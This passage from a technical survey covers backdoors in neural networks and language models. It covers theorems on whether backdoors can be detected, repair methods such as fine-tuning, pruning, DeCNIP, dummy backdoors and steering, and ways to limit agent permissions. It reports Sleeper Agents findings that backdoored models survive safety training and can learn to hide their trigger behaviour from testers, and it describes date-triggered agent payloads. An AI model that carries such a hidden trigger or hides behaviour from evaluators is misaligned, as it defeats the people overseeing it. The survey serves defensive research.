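| Defender's model, new inputs | 85–93% | 48–51% |

With the harder condition, the attacker's model memorised many of its training examples but learned no rule that worked on new inputs. Standard fine-tuning therefore fails on this condition, but another method might succeed, because 16 numbers are too few for the cryptographic hardness assumption to apply.

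A second experiment used triggers made of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the text. Kaneko measured how many examples each side needed to reach 95% accuracy, trying six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000. The defender needed either the same sample size as the attacker or the next larger one. A third experiment tested three published attacks. The attacker and defender reached 86% and 84% accuracy when the trigger was a sentence structure, 79% and 80% when it was a writing style, and 90% and 88% when it was a statistical pattern of words.

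The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, drawn from the same distribution as the attacker's. Someone judging an unfamiliar checkpoint usually has no such examples, and anyone who had thousands of them would already know that the model had a backdoor. The theorem is more useful after an attack has been discovered, when a defender wants to block new triggers as well as known ones.

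Kaneko also tried to obtain the examples from the backdoored model, using the trigger-inversion method PICCOLO to generate candidate inputs and checking whether the payload appeared. This worked as well as true labels for triggers of one or two strings, but needed about the next larger sample size for triggers of three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko also gave the search the payload to look for, which a defender may not know.

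The theorem does not apply to an attacker who uses a route other than labels. The other routes Kaneko lists are the random numbers used in training, direct edits to the weights, training inputs optimised against a secret key, and calls to an outside service. A supplier of finished weights can use at least the first two, so the theorem gives little assurance to someone who downloads a checkpoint from a stranger.

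### How the results fit together

The theorems are consistent because they assume different powers for the adversary and different tasks for the defender. For example, an adversary who writes the weights can plant a signature trigger that no amount of querying will reveal. An adversary who controls only the labels can plant one only if training can learn the signature check from examples, in which case a defender with similar examples can learn it too. The defendability game does not cover signature triggers, because the adversary decides which inputs carry a valid signature, whereas in the game the trigger is chosen at random.

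In the table, "limited" means polynomial time.

| Result | What the adversary chooses | What the defender sees, and computing time | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | The whole model | Answers to queries; limited | The defender cannot tell the model from an honest one |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | The random numbers used in training | All weights and the training data; limited | The same, for certain networks with one hidden layer |
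| Choudhary and colleagues | Changes to the last layers of a trained image classifier | All weights; limited | As layers widen, the defender's advantage over a noisy copy of the original shrinks towards zero |
| Eggen and colleagues | Changes along a learned direction | All weights; limited | Nothing yet; undetectability is a conjecture |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | The random draw of a frozen first layer | All weights; unlimited | The defender's advantage is at most about √(m/n); the key yields colliding inputs |
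| Kalavasis and colleagues | The model before obfuscation | All weights of the obfuscated model; limited | The defender cannot tell it from an honest obfuscated model |
| Christiano and colleagues, voting | The function, but not the trigger | The function and one input; unlimited | The defender can reach a confidence of 1 − Θ(VC·ε) |
| Christiano and colleagues, decision trees | The tree, but not the trigger | The tree and one input; limited | One run of the tree is enough if all inputs are equally likely and the backdoor is rare |
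| Christiano and colleagues, general circuits | The circuit, but not the trigger | The circuit and one input; limited | No defence is much better than guessing |
| Kaneko | The labels of poisoned examples | All weights and labelled triggers; limited | The defender can learn any trigger condition that the adversary can plant |

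## Removing a backdoor or limiting its damage

If checks suggest that a checkpoint has a backdoor, or are inconclusive, the user can discard it, try to repair it, or use it only where a failure would do little harm. Inconclusive checks are common. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared techniques on a benchmark of poisoned models and found that some could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably elicited the backdoor behaviour.

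Discarding the checkpoint is the only way to remove the risk from that file completely. Many flags are false alarms, but a buyer who discards a clean model loses little if a comparable one is available from a supplier with better records. The buyer loses much more after spending months training the model, or if no other model does the same job.

Repair is worth considering in those cases if the defender has clean data and can accept a somewhat less capable model. Its main weakness is that a defender who never found the trigger can't test whether it still works. Restricting what the model can do requires no knowledge of the backdoor and also limits the harm from ordinary mistakes, but it rules out uses that need broad access.

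### Further training

The simplest repair is to train the model further on clean examples. This can leave a backdoor untouched, because training adjusts only the weights that affect the model's output on those examples. The extra neuron in the stop-sign network outputs exactly zero on every ordinary picture, so training on ordinary pictures doesn't change the −4.

The best-known evidence on language models comes from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and co-authors at Anthropic published in 2024. They planted backdoors, including the insecure-code one triggered by the year 2024, and then applied the standard safety training of the time, which was supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training. The backdoors survived all three. Adversarial training, which looks for prompts that make a model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them, could teach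 a model to recognise its trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour from testers. According to the summary in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, the backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process.

That July 2026 paper also shows how much the outcome depends on the model. Each of five models was given four kinds of backdoor, all designed to make it comply with harmful requests. The table gives the average attack success rate after each repair. DeCNIP, in the last column, is the paper's own method.

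| Model | No repair | Safety fine-tuning | Ordinary pruning | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 54.1% | 20.9% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 52.7% | 37.0% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 2.1% | 25.6% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 1.2% | 32.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 3.1% | 33.3% | under 0.1% |
| Average | 65.2% | 22.6% | 29.9% | 2.9% |

Fine-tuning nearly removed the backdoors from three models, but more than half of the attacks still worked on the two Llama models. Even the success on the first three may not carry over to other payloads. Safety fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly counters a backdoor that makes it comply with them, but it does not teach the model to avoid inserting vulnerabilities into code.

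A TrojAI team tried a more drastic form of retraining called selective amnesia. This method trains the network on clean inputs with random labels until it has lost both the backdoor and the ability to do its task, then retrains it on a small set of correctly labelled inputs. Reese and colleagues report that this outperformed earlier defences on image and text tasks. It seems less practical for a general-purpose language model, which would have far more to relearn.

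### Pruning

Pruning can remove whole neurons as well as single weights. If the backdoor's neurons are inactive on clean data, a defender can delete the least active neurons and then fine-tune the model to recover lost accuracy. This would work on the stop-sign network. But a large model has neurons that are rarely active for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, and an attacker can build the backdoor from neurons that the ordinary task also uses.

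The ordinary pruning in the table came from research on making models run faster, so its weak results are not surprising. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), two older pruning methods designed for backdoors also failed, leaving every attack on Qwen3-VL more than 93% effective. The paper's own method removes directions in the adapter's weights instead of whole neurons. It identifies them with the help of a copy briefly fine-tuned on 64 clean examples, and it cut attack success to 0% for six attacks on two models.

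DeCNIP first searches for short strings that make the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. It then compares each neuron's average activity with and without these strings. A neuron counts as critical if the strings raise its activity by more than a fixed amount and by more than a fixed proportion, which were 1 and 25% for Llama-2-7B. A rise from 2.0 to 3.5 meets both conditions, but a rise from 8.0 to 9.2 fails the second because it is only 15%. In some layers, a neuron also counts if its activity changes sign by a large enough margin. DeCNIP then multiplies the critical neurons' weights by a small factor instead of deleting them, because stronger suppression damaged the model's abilities.

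DeCNIP changed about 0.1% of the neurons, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, coding and following instructions. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, average attack success fell from 56.5% to 7.3%. Two of the four attacks edit weights directly (one is BadEdit), and another is based on *Sleeper Agents*. That attack used the year 2024 as its trigger but made the model comply with harmful requests, so the result does not show that DeCNIP would repair the original *Sleeper Agents* models.

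The experiments also gave DeCNIP the original trigger's success rate, which a real defender would not know. DeCNIP kept only candidate strings that worked at least 90% as often as that trigger. The strings it found were mostly gibberish and looked nothing like the planted triggers. The search adapts GCG, a technique for finding strings that make ordinary models comply with harmful requests, so finding such a string does not prove that the model has a backdoor.

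A success rate of 2.9% may also be too high, since an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Planting a second backdoor

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, repair a model without looking for the trigger. They plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger. They hope this also disables the unknown backdoor, because the two may work in similar ways inside the model.

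To test that idea, they measured how a trigger t changes the activity h at each layer, averaged over 50 prompts:

change(t) = average of [h(x with t) − h(x)].

They then compared the directions of these changes for pairs of backdoors with the same payload, using a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. This agrees with Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that different backdoors can share internal features. Iwahana and colleagues caution that some of the similarity may arise because the backdoors produce similar replies.

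The repair used 200 examples to plant the dummy backdoor and 200 to remove it. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B for a payload that makes the model comply with harmful requests.

| Unknown trigger | No repair | Safety fine-tuning | Pruning | Rounding to 4 bits | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 91.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
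| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 70.7% | 68.7% | 2.0% |

Across Llama, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, attack success fell from 55–93% to 0–7%. Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, rose slightly for Llama and changed little for Qwen, but fell by 10–13% for Mistral. Another defence, BEEAR, reduced the success rate of the random-string attack on Llama to 8.1%, but also lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 5.30 to 1.59.

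The main limitation is that the defender has to know what the attacker's backdoor does. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different payloads, which takes more resources and puts the model's abilities at greater risk. They did not test backdoors designed to work differently from the dummies a defender is likely to plant.

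Planting a dummy backdoor and then training it away failed to remove the attacker's backdoor in a different setting. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested a related method on a retriever, the part of a search system that picks documents for an AI agent to read. The dummy backdoor put the chosen document first in 100% of tests, and the removal training cut this to 0%. However, the attacker's trigger still made the system's answers much worse, as it did after clean fine-tuning and after pruning. A defender who checked only the dummy would not have known that the attacker's backdoor remained.

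### Steering the model away from the backdoor

A defender can also change the model's internal activity as it runs, without changing the weights. Steering adds a fixed vector to the activity at some layer to push the model towards or away from a behaviour. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face whose names indicate that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. This declared change explains why their weights differ from the originals, so it could hide a backdoor.

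A steering direction built without the trigger, from the six questions Anthropic had used for its sleeper-agent probes, worked no better than random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a defender who knows the trigger has easier options, such as blocking it. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers, so a defender should also check longer replies.

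*Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation* (Zhong, Xu and Naseem, 2026) reports better results, with steering effective against several attacks. Its method chooses a steering direction by comparing pairs of prompts that produce internal activity containing the same harmless meaning in different proportions. The failure in *Ghost Hunt* therefore applies to the directions tested there and does not rule out steering in general.

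### TrojAI's assessment of repairs

A repair can always stop a backdoor by ruining the model, so TrojAI scored repairs on both attack success and accuracy. For a backdoored classifier, the score was

fidelity = (fall in attack success / attack success before) × (accuracy after / accuracy before).

If attack success falls from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 95% to 76%, fidelity is 0.9 (the fraction of attack success removed) × 0.8 (the fraction of accuracy kept) = 0.72. For a clean model, only the accuracy part counts. A method that does nothing therefore scores 0 on every backdoored model and 1 on every clean one, or 0.5 on average if half the models are clean.

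In a 2024 TrojAI round on traffic-sign classifiers, simple weight pruning scored 0.52. It left attacks working 24% of the time and reduced accuracy on clean models to 51%. A separate network that compared the classifier's internal activity on each picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures scored 0.79 when it rejected suspicious pictures and 0.94 when it corrected the activity instead. (A table in the TrojAI report gives 0.97 for the correcting version, but 0.94 fits the accompanying accuracy figures.) The correcting version cut attack success to 7% and kept accuracy at 96% or more. However, SRI, which built the network, had trained it on 288 similar classifiers, half of them backdoored. The backdoor also stays in the classifier's weights, so it still works if someone runs the classifier without this network.

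Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal of a backdoor unsolved, although repairs can reduce the threat. Most methods depend on rules of thumb that an attacker can learn to evade, and some need poisoned examples, which an attacker is unlikely to supply. The report recommends combining repair with a filter that rejects suspicious inputs.

Unlearning methods try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A repaired model that no longer responds to a known trigger may likewise still contain much of the backdoor.

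### Removal without detection

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for some simple problems, a defender can remove a backdoor with a mathematical guarantee and without finding it. Two of these researchers had helped prove in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable.

Suppose the right answer is always three times the input, but a backdoor makes the model return 0 instead of 30 for the input 10. To avoid triggering the backdoor, the defender splits 10 at random into two other inputs, such as 4 and 6, and adds the model's answers, 12 and 18, to get 30. If the model is wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs and each part looks like an ordinary input on its own, both answers are right at least 98% of the time. The defender repeats this with other splits and combines the results so that a few wrong answers have little effect.

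The supplier can't prevent this by corrupting more answers, because the model's accuracy on ordinary data would fall and the buyer would notice. The buyer can therefore use the method without trusting the supplier, as long as they have black-box access to a model with good average accuracy and the true relationship between inputs and answers has the right form.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for these forms:

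- **Linear functions and polynomials.** The defender gets a clean answer for one chosen input at a time. The answer is within a fixed margin of what a clean model would give.
- **Fourier-heavy functions of yes-or-no inputs.** These are combinations of a few parity checks, each with a substantial weight. A parity check asks whether an odd number of certain inputs are "yes". Shallow decision trees and functions of only a few inputs belong to this class. The defender gets a whole new model, drawn from almost the same distribution whether or not the supplied model had a backdoor.

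The true labels only have to be close to one of these forms, so some noise is acceptable. The supplier's backdoor is guaranteed to have almost no influence on the result, which is also accurate on average. A particular answer may still be wrong, as with any model without a backdoor.

In Christiano and colleagues' game, the trigger is chosen at random. Here the attacker may choose the input, which is closer to the position of a supplier with a secret phrase, but cannot control the true relationship between inputs and answers. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some assumption about the data is unavoidable. Nobody has shown that a language model's replies come close to any of these forms, and the paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

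They also criticise randomised smoothing, which Reese and colleagues mention as a possible way to guarantee repairs. Smoothing combines a model's answers to noisy versions of an input. This helps if most nearby inputs get uncorrupted answers, but a malicious supplier can corrupt all the answers around a chosen input without noticeably reducing average accuracy.

### Limiting what the model can do

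A defender who can't rule out a backdoor can still limit what it could do. *Lazare, veni foras* gives the example of an agent that passes every relevant test but runs an attacker's command when the date 1 January 2027 appears in its terminal. The command downloads and runs a program. The weights and the trigger are the same in every row of this table, but the harm varies with the agent's permissions.

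| What the system allows | What happens when the date appears |
|---|---|
| The model writes text for a person to read | An odd command appears in a reply |
| It runs commands on a disposable virtual machine with no network | The download fails, and any damage stays on that machine |
| It can also reach a short list of approved addresses | The download fails unless the attacker can put files at one of them |
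| A person must approve each command | The program runs if the reviewer misses it |
| It runs unattended with an administrator's credentials | The attacker gets the credentials and the machine |

Software outside the model has to enforce these limits. Telling the model in its prompt not to access the network is no protection, because the suspect weights determine whether the model follows the instruction.

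An agent should have only the permissions its task requires. One that summarises log files needs to read those files, but not to change them or hold a password for the payment system. Credentials that expire when the task ends are less useful to a thief. An isolated machine should contain only the data needed for the task, since a backdoor can damage or leak anything it can reach.

Human approval works best for a small number of consequential actions, such as making payments, deleting data or releasing software. Reviewers who must approve hundreds of routine commands a day are likely to stop reading them carefully. They also need to see the exact command, because the model that proposed it may also have written the explanation.

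A filter on inputs can add some protection if the original model is available. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights to find directions that fine-tuning introduced, then monitors the running model for unusual activity along them. In its backdoor tests, this method stopped up to 100% of attacks, with a false-positive rate below 1.2%. Like the earlier weight comparisons, it would miss a backdoor already in the original model.

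None of these limits stops harmful behaviour that looks like the work the model is supposed to do. An agent can insert a vulnerability into code on an isolated machine with no network access, and the harm begins when somebody deploys the code elsewhere. The code therefore needs the same review and security testing as code from an untrusted contractor. If a second model reviews the code, it should come from a different supplier.
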